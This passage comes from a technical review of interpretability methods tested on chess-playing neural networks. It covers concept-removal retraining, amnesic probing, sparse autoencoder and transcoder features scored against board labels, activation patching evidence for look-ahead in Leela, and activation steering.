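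Research on image classifiers has run into the same limit. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called "remove and retrain". The test deletes the parts of each image that an explanation method ranks as important, trains new classifiers on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than how any particular classifier works.

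A small loss is also hard to interpret, because a network may learn the concept from the examples that remain. For example, a copy that had never trained on a position with a queen on only one side lost 31.6 Elo and valued the queen only about half a pawn too low. It must have learned most of the queen's value from other positions, perhaps ones with two queens against one or ones where a queen was about to be captured. The loss measures only what the removed examples added to this indirect evidence, so it can be small even if the normal network relies heavily on the concept.

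Language models also learn from indirect evidence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes models that handled certain grammatical constructions fairly well even though these had been removed from their training text. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues found that the effect of removing evidence varies widely with what is removed. When they removed all sentences with words like "anymore" in their usual negative setting from a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on such words fell from 86 to 54 per cent, close to guessing. But when they removed sentences linking the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, accuracy on facts from Wikipedia fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent.

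Large losses have the opposite problem, since removing a concept's positions also removes everything else those positions had in common. If both queens are off the board and a pawn promotes, one side usually has the only queen. The copy trained without queen advantages therefore had no examples of what such a promotion leads to, and part of its loss may come from misjudging pawn endgames. Side effects can also be favourable. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, removing sentences about Warsaw made Warsaw a less likely wrong answer elsewhere, so a model that had missed the capital of the Czech Republic now correctly answered Prague. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they may have removed other valuable concepts too, and call for closer study.

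The drop in Elo also depends on how often the concept comes up. A misjudgement that ruins one game in a hundred lowers Elo only slightly, even if the concept is essential in that game.

Finally, the margins in the table account for chance in the games but not in training. Two networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights would differ somewhat in strength, and Pálsson and Björnsson report only one network for each concept. The image benchmark repeated each training run five times for this reason. If normal Stockfish networks typically differed by five Elo, the order of the three middle concepts would mean little, but the Elo loss for the queen concept would still stand out. Playing several normal networks against each other would show how much they differ, and each would take twelve hours to train.

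### Erasing a property from a fixed network

Another method tests the original network without retraining it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing.

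Erasing information about twelve parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7. Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet erasing that information did no damage. Across the properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage. This looks like a stronger result against probes than the one for Stockfish, but Elazar and colleagues also tested only six properties, and a confidence interval for a correlation near zero would run from roughly −0.8 to 0.8.

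The erasing procedure can destroy far more than the property it targets. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. For a finer set of 45 parts of speech, the procedure made 765 removals in a space of 768 dimensions, which left little information of any kind. A gentler method, which removes one direction for each class, reduced accuracy to 65.4 per cent, compared with 93.9 per cent when random directions were removed. BERT's predictions therefore seem to depend on parts of speech, or on something closely tied to them.

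The qualification about closely tied properties matters even when the erasure is perfectly precise. Network A has material m and king safety k as its hidden units and outputs m. Suppose that both average zero and that m rises by half a point on average for each extra point of k. To remove every linear trace of k, a method must set the second unit to zero and subtract the part of m that varies with k, which turns (m, k) into (m − k/2, 0). In the position with m = 3 and k = 2, the output falls from 3 to 2, so the network appears to use king safety even though it ignores it.

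To check for unintended damage, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the network and retrained the layers after the erasure. If accuracy recovers, they take the loss of the erased property to be enough to explain the damage. Network A would pass this control, because its output layer could learn to add k/2 back. In chess, researchers can avoid this problem in a way that is seldom possible in language. They can compute both labels exactly and fit the erasure on positions chosen so that m and k are uncorrelated, which leaves m intact and A's output unchanged.

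## Learned features scored against the board

Probing and retraining both start from a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a network's activations into thousands of features without using labels. Researchers still have to work out what each feature represents, and in chess they can check their interpretation against exact labels.

### How autoencoders and transcoders work

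Let x be the activations of one layer, for example 512 numbers. The autoencoder computes an activation fᵢ(x) for each of several thousand features, as a weighted sum of the numbers in x with negative results set to zero. It then rebuilds the layer as

x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is a direction of length 1 belonging to feature i and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise

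‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ fᵢ(x),

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activation of the features, so training leaves only a few of them active at a time. The hope is that each feature will then stand for one thing.

The sparsity penalty doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will learn a separate feature for each piece. Suppose a layer stores "pawn on e4" and "knight on f3" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. When both pieces are there, separate features for them incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for the combination reproduces the same activations with a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. If the two pieces often appear together and the autoencoder has spare features, training favours the combined feature.

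A transcoder uses the same idea to imitate a computation. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between squares or words, and an MLP, which then processes each one separately. The transcoder reads the input x of the MLP and tries to reproduce its output y. For their transcoder on Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues minimised

mean of (y − ŷ)² + λ · mean of tanh(c πᵢ fᵢ(x)),

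where πᵢ measures how strongly feature i contributes to the output and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. Other designs drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest activations for each input.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Researchers had no agreed way to tell a good autoencoder from a bad one, because nobody knows which features a language model has. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games to get a list of features that a good autoencoder should find. They trained over 500 autoencoders on each of two small language models, ChessGPT and OthelloGPT. ChessGPT had learned from the text of 16 million human chess games, and OthelloGPT from 20 million random games of Othello, in which players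 place discs and flip the opposing discs they enclose.

The main chess list has 768 labels, one for each kind of piece on each square. Another list covers strategic facts such as forks and pins. To compare a feature with a label, Karvonen and colleagues count the feature as "on" when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum.

Suppose White has a knight on f3 in 200 of 1,000 positions, and a feature is on in 100 positions, 95 of which have the knight. Its precision, the share of its "on" positions that are correct, is 95/100 = 0.95. Its recall, the share of the knights that it finds, is 95/200 = 0.475. The F1 score combines the two:

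F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.63.

Coverage is the F1 of the best feature for each label, averaged over the list of labels. Board reconstruction combines features. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues record which labels each feature predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a label is true whenever any feature recorded for it is on, and compute the F1 of the resulting board.

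Suppose a second feature in the example is on in 110 positions, including the 105 with a knight that the first one misses. Its F1 is 0.68, which is what the label contributes to coverage. At least one of the two features is on in each of the 200 positions with a knight and in ten without one, for a combined F1 of 0.98. A label that the autoencoder has split between several features can therefore have low coverage and still be easy to reconstruct.

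| Best score for piece positions | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random-weight comparison shows that the features depend on what the network learned, at least for piece positions. The probes show that the activations contain almost all the information about where the pieces stand, so the autoencoders missed some of it. (Karvonen and colleagues' label-by-label results give a lower chess reconstruction score of 0.67, perhaps for a different set of autoencoders.) The published Othello coverage of 0.52 may be too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, point out that the scoring code divides by 192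 labels although only 128 can score, which caps coverage at 0.667. If the 0.52 came from the same code, the average over those 128 labels is 0.78.

The random-weight comparison is less favourable for some of the strategic labels.

| Label (about the player to move) | Linear probe, F1 | Coverage, trained network | Coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture a pawn en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
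| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.96 for the queen is only slightly better than the 0.93 that random weights give. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so a feature that tracks the length of the text can predict this label fairly well. Even a feature that is always on, and so doesn't distinguish any positions, gets a score above zero. If a label is true in a share p of positions, such a feature has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For example, if the player can give check in 35 per cent of positions, the F1 is 0.52.

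Karvonen and colleagues guarded against the same problem by excluding pieces on their starting squares from their piece labels. When they included those pieces, the reconstruction score for ChessGPT's first layer, which has very little information about the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

### Comparing autoencoder designs

Karvonen and colleagues meant the scores to guide the design of better autoencoders. Larger autoencoders got higher scores than smaller ones when older measures, such as how well the network performs with reconstructed activations, showed no difference.

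The scores were less informative about a later design. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced an autoencoder meant to prevent absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over some of the cases of a general one. In one small language model, a feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once "Lily" had its own feature. The new autoencoder contains smaller nested ones that must each reconstruct the activations alone, which keeps general features intact. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, it cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. On ChessGPT, its coverage and reconstruction scores did not differ significantly from those of four older designs, except that they were slightly worse when more than about 150 features were active.

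Absorption lowers a feature's recall, so it should also lower coverage. Either absorption matters less in ChessGPT, or some other effect of the design cancels the gain. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 active features is a lot for a layer of 512 numbers, and they give more weight to their results for Gemma.

The scores can still separate some designs. Cao and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs on OthelloGPT, all with roughly 220 active features, and reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Some of that range may have causes other than design, since five of the autoencoders came from Karvonen and colleagues, and Cao's group trained the other three on rescaled activations.

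Measures for ordinary language models have similar problems. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that the eight measures in a widely used benchmark rank designs differently, and that an audit advised against using two of them. The rank correlation between measures was 0.44 across designs but only 0.08 across versions that differed in a single setting. So it isn't clear that chess scores are a worse guide than the alternatives.

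### Thirty features for check

Check has a perfect score in the table above. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that scored as perfect classifiers of check on Karvonen and colleagues' measures, to find out whether the features really represented "in check" and whether they affected the network's predictions. They did the work in five days and warn that it may contain bugs.

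Many of the features were narrower than the label. One was active mainly for checks by a knight, and another for checks from the side by a rook or queen. Kutasov and Steinberg explain that many of the features are active only in check but miss many checks, so "perfect" must refer to precision for those features.

ChessGPT reads and writes games one character at a time. Almost half of the autoencoder's features were active mostly at one kind of place in the text, such as after the full stop before White's move or after the "x" that marks a capture. Karvonen and colleagues had scored features only after the full stop. Kutasov and Steinberg therefore think many of the 30 features have no effect on the prediction there, even though they classify check perfectly.

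To test the effect directly, the researchers set all 30 features to 30 per cent of their maximum and left the other activations unchanged. The network's score for "K", the letter that begins a king move, rose sharply whether or not the position included a check. As a group, then, the features influence the output as their name suggests. The change also raised the scores of characters that cannot come next, probably because some of the features belong to other places in the text.

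Their last experiment casts doubt on the name. Game records mark a check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". The sign is redundant, since the moves already determine whether the king is in check, and ChessGPT predicts it correctly about 97 per cent of the time. "White is in check" and "the last move ended in a plus sign" agree in every correctly written game, so scores computed on such games cannot show which of the two a feature represents. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign but left the check in place, almost none of the 30 features became active, so nearly all of them had been responding to the sign.

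Removing the plus sign that marks check lowered ChessGPT's chance of making a legal move from nearly 100 per cent to about 60. Kutasov and Steinberg would have expected a larger drop if the network could no longer detect the check at all, so it probably has another way to detect it. The altered text is also unlike anything in training, and ChessGPT may treat the missing sign as evidence that there is no check. In that case, the features could represent the network's conclusion about the board after all.

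### Leela's features and what changing them does

Leela's input is the board itself, so it can't use punctuation as a shortcut. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed all 15 layers of a Leela network called BT4, training a transcoder for every MLP and a similar replacement for every attention part. Each feature of an attention replacement carries a single number from some squares to others, so its source squares can be identified. Every layer has 16,384 features of each kind, and 30 of each are active on a square. The replacements explain more than 60 per cent of the variance in what they imitate, so a substantial part of some components could remain unexplained.

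To name a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active, wrote a rule, and measured how well the rule predicted the feature's activity.

| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight is here | 100% | 100% |
| The player's own knight can reach this square | 100% | 61.3% |
| The network's preferred move ends here | 99.2% | 78.7% |
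| The player's own pawn can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The network's preferred move starts here | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| A check will cost the player this rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The knight feature comes from the first layer and only repeats information in the input. The feature for the start of a move is harder to judge. A move starts on only one of 64 squares, so a precision of 88 per cent is far above chance, but the feature misses more than 98 per cent of the squares it supposedly marks. Its F1 is 0.03, so it would score almost nothing on coverage, and board reconstruction would exclude it because its precision is below 95 per cent.

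Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, in which this feature marks the start of one particular kind of move and other features mark the start of other kinds. They may be right, but then the label "the move starts here" is too broad, and the correct label is still unknown. Unlike the other labels in the table, this one and the one for the end of a move come from the network's own output instead of the position.

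Three chess players also rated how consistent the features were, from 1 to 5, without knowing which kind they were looking at. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the network's original MLP neurons 2.05.

Lin and colleagues went beyond matching by changing features inside the original network. They added a multiple α of a feature's contribution to the activations, then ran the rest of the network. Setting α = −1 removes the contribution. For a given move, they kept the features whose removal most changed the move's probability, linked those that affected one another, and called the resulting diagram a reasoning pathway.

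In the main case, White's queen on h3, supported by a bishop on d3, can capture the pawn on h7 and give mate. Leela gives the mate a probability of 28.8 per cent, lower than the 35.8 per cent it gives a pawn capture on g7. The failure is unusual, since the network solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

Three attention features carry information from the bishop's square to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the probability of the mate to 23.4 per cent. Subtracting twice their contributions lowered it to 0.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues justify the doubling by noting that features in several layers do similar work, but it may produce activations that no real position would, so the drop to 23.4 per cent is better evidence of how much the network depends on them.

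Another feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank. Black has a rook on f7 and a knight on g7, and the feature is active on g7 but not on h7, because the knight blocks the rook. Lin and colleagues copied the activation from g7 to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there. The mate's probability fell to 9.3 per cent, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 disappeared. This is their most convincing result, because the effect is in the direction the feature's name implies and the copied value is one the feature already takes on this board. Copying an unrelated feature of the same strength to h7 would show how much of the drop comes simply from disturbing the network's activations there.

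Lin and colleagues also tried to explain why Leela gives the mate a low probability. Taking White's pawn off g2 raises that probability to 91.7 per cent, and removing the first-layer feature for the pawn raises it to 90.6 per cent. The close match is unsurprising, because deleting a first-layer feature that detects the pawn is almost the same as deleting the pawn. In their explanation, the pawn makes White's queen and king seem secure, so the network gives the attack less weight. But changing the later features that supposedly carry this judgement had only small effects. Weakening one that responds to queen exchanges raised the mate's probability by 3.6 points, and moving a threat feature from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Most of the pawn's effect of over 60 points must therefore take some other route, or depend on many features together.

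The case studies come from selected positions, but Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of Leela's two top-rated moves across many positions. On average, the sets of the 100 most influential features for each move shared 7 per cent of their combined members, compared with 0.2 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was 1.6 per cent when the network rated one move far above the other and 8.4 per cent when it rated them about equally. These figures don't depend on whether the features were named correctly.

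The interventions therefore show that the output depends on some of these features, which the rule tests can't establish. But cutting the bishop features would have had the same effect if they carried something broader than bishop control, because an intervention acts on a direction in the activations regardless of its label.

### Features that nobody could name

Published lists of features tend to show the ones that researchers understood. Monroe and colleagues avoided this selection bias with Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves. They took the first 20 features, which are in arbitrary order, from each of two layers of their transcoder and described the squares where each feature was most active.

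Their captions describe 38 of the 40 features. Six are marked "Not interpretable", and one more "Not fully interpretable". If the 38 are a random sample, the share of features in these two layers that nobody could name is probably between 7 and 30 per cent. It may be higher in other layers, since Monroe and colleagues chose these two partly because their features seemed easiest to interpret.

Some of the named features are very specific. One marks squares where the player can advance a pawn to attack an enemy bishop, and another marks an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends. Other names combine two different patterns, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". Monroe and colleagues did not measure precision or recall, so the descriptions apply only to the squares where each feature is most active. The ChessGPT and Leela results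 suggest that many of the descriptions would be less accurate in a full test.

### What the scores leave out

None of the Maia-3 features just described is on Karvonen and colleagues' lists. An autoencoder that learned the pawn advance against a bishop would not score higher on coverage for it, though a programmer could write an exact label for it in a few lines. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their lists reflect their own ideas about chess. *Playing Dumb* likewise used a list of 93 concepts to monitor its autoencoders for Maia-2 before using the autoencoders' features to steer the network. A longer list can cover more of the quantities that somebody has thought of, but no list can include a useful quantity that has no chess name.

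Features that the network doesn't use can also score high. Network A from the theory section has material m and king safety k as its hidden units and outputs only m. An autoencoder on that layer has to reproduce both numbers, so it must represent king safety somehow, and a feature for it would match the label perfectly. A transcoder from that layer to the output only has to reproduce m, so it can leave king safety out. This advantage of transcoders is limited in a deep network, because later layers may not use the output that a transcoder reproduces.

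The best argument for the scores is that they expose bad methods. If an autoencoder can't find a knight on f3, there is little reason to trust it to find facts that nobody has thought of. A chess coverage of 0.48 is therefore a warning, since the probes show that a single direction is enough to read almost every piece on almost every square. But the network can also cause a low score. Probes reach only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins, so ChessGPT may not represent these clearly enough for any method to find them.

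The argument is weaker in the other direction, because it assumes that an autoencoder that does well on the listed facts will also do well on unlisted ones. Researchers who choose among hundreds of autoencoders by score may just be picking those that suit the list. They could test this assumption by choosing an autoencoder for its score on piece positions alone and checking whether it also beats the others on forks, pins and en passant captures.

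## Changing activations inside Leela and other players

Lin and colleagues intervened on features extracted with transcoders. Leela's design also allows a simpler intervention that needs no auxiliary network, in which a researcher replaces the activations of a single square and checks whether the network's top move changes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used this intervention to test whether Leela looks ahead, meaning that moves it could play later help determine the move it plays now. They tested the network without tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen in a single run of the network.

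### Swapping one square's activations

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives mate. The researchers count both sides' moves, so the rook move is the third move. Its target square is h4.

They also made an altered board that differs from the original only on h6, a square on the file along which the rook gives mate. On the altered board, Leela no longer favours the knight move. To patch an activation, they ran the network on the altered board and saved its activations. They then ran it on the original board, replaced the activations of one square, such as h4, with the saved ones at one layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If this sharply lowers the probability of the knight move, the activations on h4 contain information that differs between the two boards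 and that the later layers use.

They measured the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1.88, for example, lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent, but one of 99 per cent only to 94 per cent.

The square that matters most changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is h6, the only square on which the two inputs differ. In the middle layers it is h4, which the rook reaches only on the third move. In the last layers it is g6, because the policy head scores each move from the activations on its start and end squares.

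The same pattern held across about 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. As a strict comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the roughly sixty squares that were neither altered nor the target of the first or third move. These largest effects averaged 0.55.

### What the labels contribute

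The puzzles come from a Lichess collection that gives the winning line for each position, and these lines are the labels. Anyone can check a line that ends in mate, but the other lines depend on an engine's evaluation.

The labels helped select positions where looking ahead seemed necessary. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and a small network of 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent and Leela gave each at least 50 per cent. The small network also had to rate the opponent's reply as likely, so the lines they kept were close to forced.

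They used the small network again to choose the altered boards. A typical position has a few hundred candidates, each with an extra pawn, a missing pawn or a piece on a different square. They kept changes that lowered Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10 per cent but hardly affected the small network. Such a change spoils the winning line for a reason that a weak player misses.

The labels also identify the important square in each puzzle. That square varies from puzzle to puzzle, so without the labels nobody could average the effect over thousands of them. But the labels can't create the effect. If Leela's choice had nothing to do with the listed line, patching the third move's target square should have no more effect than patching other squares, unless such target squares matter for another reason, such as being close to the enemy king.

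In a blog post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner writes that engines much stronger than the network provide ground truth about the "correct" reason for any move. An engine can show that the knight move wins because of rook to h4, but the evidence that Leela plays it for this reason comes from patching.

The selection also limits how far the result generalizes. The puzzles used are 2.5 per cent of a collection whose positions are already unusually tactical, and Jenner adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions.

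### A route from the third move to the first

If h4 holds information about the mate, that information has to reach g6 before the policy head can use it. Each attention head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights, which set how much each square receives from every other. When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, a head in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. They then set one of its 4,096 weights to zero, which controls what the first move's target square receives from the third move's target square. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

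This route does not explain every puzzle. In 83 per cent of puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when Black captures on g6. In the other 17 per cent, removing the 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the single weight, so the head may have a different function in those puzzles.

Other heads seem to help compute what the third move leads to. Of Leela's 360 heads, 78 match how a particular type of piece moves, for example by connecting squares that are a knight's move apart. In puzzles with longer lines, Jenner and colleagues cut the connections out of the third move's target square only in heads that match the piece making that move, and left the connection to the move's starting square intact. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect, which is good evidence that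 the damage was specific.

They also trained a probe to find the third move's target. Given the first move's target t, it scores every square y by

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c,

where h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares and training fixes U, V and c. After layer 12 the probe chose the right square in 92 per cent of puzzles that it had not trained on. Probes on a copy of Leela with random weights managed 15 per cent. The trained network therefore encodes the third move, while the patching and attention results show that it uses information on that move's target square.

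### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to lines of seven moves, counting both sides, and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 matters most in puzzles like the knight sacrifice, where the first two moves land on the same square and the third goes elsewhere. It matters more if the line ends in mate. When all three moves land on one square, as in a series of captures, two heads in layer 11 have larger effects. When all three squares differ, no single head has a strong effect. Leela therefore seems to look ahead using several mechanisms, which work in different kinds of position.

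Patching the fifth move's target also lowered the log-odds in most groups of puzzles. The effect was strong when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square and the fifth move landed on a different one. It was barely visible when the fourth and fifth moves landed on the same square. The third move's effect varied in a similar way, and Cruz concludes that Leela applies similar mechanisms at different points in a line. Probes for the seventh move's target had low accuracy, but did better than probes on a random network.

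The network encodes the opponent's moves but may not use them. Probes could recover the squares where those moves land, but in puzzles where the opponent's move had a target square of its own, patching the activations on that square had no significant direct effect.

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line in each puzzle, so Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that information about both lines affects the output in the same run. But when two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that weakens one strengthens the other, so the result doesn't establish that Leela compares the two lines.

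### Looking ahead or recognising a pattern

A commenter on Jenner's post objected that these methods cannot distinguish looking ahead from recognising a pattern. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as a Black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a Black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6. This network would also need the information on h4, so patching that square would do the same damage. The commenter uses "looking ahead" to mean a general procedure that goes through the predicted moves and evaluates the resulting positions. Such a procedure would work even for a mating pattern that never occurred in training.

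Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network might learn that a bishop can block a mate on h4, block one on any square of the h-file, or block any mate by a rook. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and pointed to the attention heads, which seem to do the same thing in a broad range of positions.

Shared heads are evidence against Leela having a separate rule for every pattern, but they don't show that Leela works out the position after rook to h4 and evaluates it. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Two algorithms passed the same causal test even in the tiny XOR network discussed earlier, so it would be surprising if only one algorithm fitted the evidence about Leela.

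The commenter suggested an experiment that might settle the question. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether there is a forced mate, but leave one tactic out of the examples for the second task. A network that looks ahead should still predict the mate, because it can already choose the moves and evaluate where they lead. Jenner expected a network to generalize to a very narrow tactic whether or not it looks ahead, so researchers would have to leave out a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank.

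### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

Even if Leela looks ahead successfully, it may still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues discovered this using the logit lens, which reads a move from each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the policy head. These moves get better with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from about 350 for the raw input to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,270 for the full network.

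They call a puzzle "forgotten" if its solution was dropped, and they chose the 8,648 forgotten puzzles with filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. In one example, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 and then mate with a rook on a1. After the second-to-last layer, the sacrifice has a probability of 57 per cent and a quiet pawn move has 9 per cent. At the output, the pawn move leads by 36.1 per cent to 36.0.

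A layer can rank the right move first without having solved the puzzle. In this example the queen sacrifice already had 63 per cent after the first layer, which suggests a crude preference for captures with check. With so many layers, one may also be right by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9 per cent of the puzzles they could use for patching, patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95 per cent of patches to random squares.

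They then tested whether the correct move ranked first because of this information. From the puzzles that passed the patching test, they took the 2,068 in which the correct move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer, and set the single weight in the layer-12 head to zero. The correct move fell from first place in 29.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent when they removed the head's other 4,095 weights instead. Removing the corresponding weight in a layer-13 head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for a similar control. So Leela needed look-ahead to rank the solution first in a large minority of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, since the information can also take other routes.

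In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chooses. As in the queen ending discussed earlier, these ratings come from separate runs on the later positions, so the evidence that Leela had found the solution before choosing another move comes from the middle layers.

A network that plays a wrong move may therefore still have computed the right one. Finding a real algorithm inside a network also isn't enough to predict its output, because look-ahead was active in most of these puzzles but something else determined the move.

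### Steering Leela away from caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspect that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent Leela chooses a quiet move instead. Leela seems to lose most of the solutions at the end, since it still solves 63.4 per cent of the puzzles after the attention part of the last layer.

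Using their measure of Leela's preference for Stockfish 8 terms, described earlier, they found that the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test whether this matters, they computed the direction in the activations that most increases such a preference, using positions from ordinary play. They then added a multiple of it to the activations of a layer:

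h′ = h + α · n · d,

where d is the direction with length 1, n is the average length of the layer's activations and α sets the strength.

The best result came from steering the second-to-last layer with α = −0.5 along the direction for reducing the opponent's threats, which made Leela give those threats less weight. This raised the share of solved puzzles in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with the strength chosen on one half of the set and tested on the other. Fifty random directions, tested the same way, did far worse on average. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the separate collection of 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

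The safety direction beat the random ones, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would have helped. The comparison doesn't show that Leela has a separate quantity for safety, and directions for other Stockfish terms also beat the random ones, though by less. The added vector is also large, half as long as the activations.

Puzzles reward risk, so steering Leela towards riskier moves should help even when no layer had found the solution. In the general set, Leela with steering solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved and 62.4 per cent of the forgotten ones, which an earlier layer had solved. The gap suggests that steering works better when the network has already found the move, but Leela may also have been closer to choosing the right move in the forgotten puzzles before steering.

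On the forgotten puzzles, Leela's policy falls short of its own training target as well as the labelled solution. The policy head is trained to imitate a search, not to solve puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles to check whether it favoured the correct moves. On average, it devoted 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move.

### When an intervention does damage

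A network may fail after an intervention because the new activations are unlike any that occurred in training, rather than because it lost information it needs. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, found a clear example in a 14-billion-parameter language model. The model receives a chess position as text and takes four silent steps before it writes its answer. In each step, its last activations become the next input without first becoming a word. Many researchers treat such "latent thoughts" as a scratchpad that the model consults.

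Kshirsagar used 1,000 positions to compare the model's normal behaviour with its behaviour under five interventions on these steps. The last column is the share of legal moves divided by the share of answers in the required format.

| Content of the four steps | Answers in required format (%) | Legal moves (%) | Legal moves per 100 well-formed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | 100 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
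| The same average vector for every board | 100 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of matching length | 100 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Steps removed | 100 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| A padding token | 83.3 | 46.1 | 55.3 |
| Zeros | 19.0 | 11.3 | 59.5 |

Replacing the thoughts with an average vector or random noise made no significant difference, so the model doesn't depend on what they contain. They contain little about the position, since the vectors for different boards are almost identical (cosine similarity of about 0.99). A researcher who tried only zeros would probably conclude that the model depends on its thoughts.

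The last column suggests that the zeros hardly affected the model's chess and mainly stopped it from writing a readable answer, although the readable answers may come from easier positions. The padding token was meant as a control, to keep the text at its original length. It did more damage than removing the steps, because the model had learned to ignore that token and now had to attend to it.

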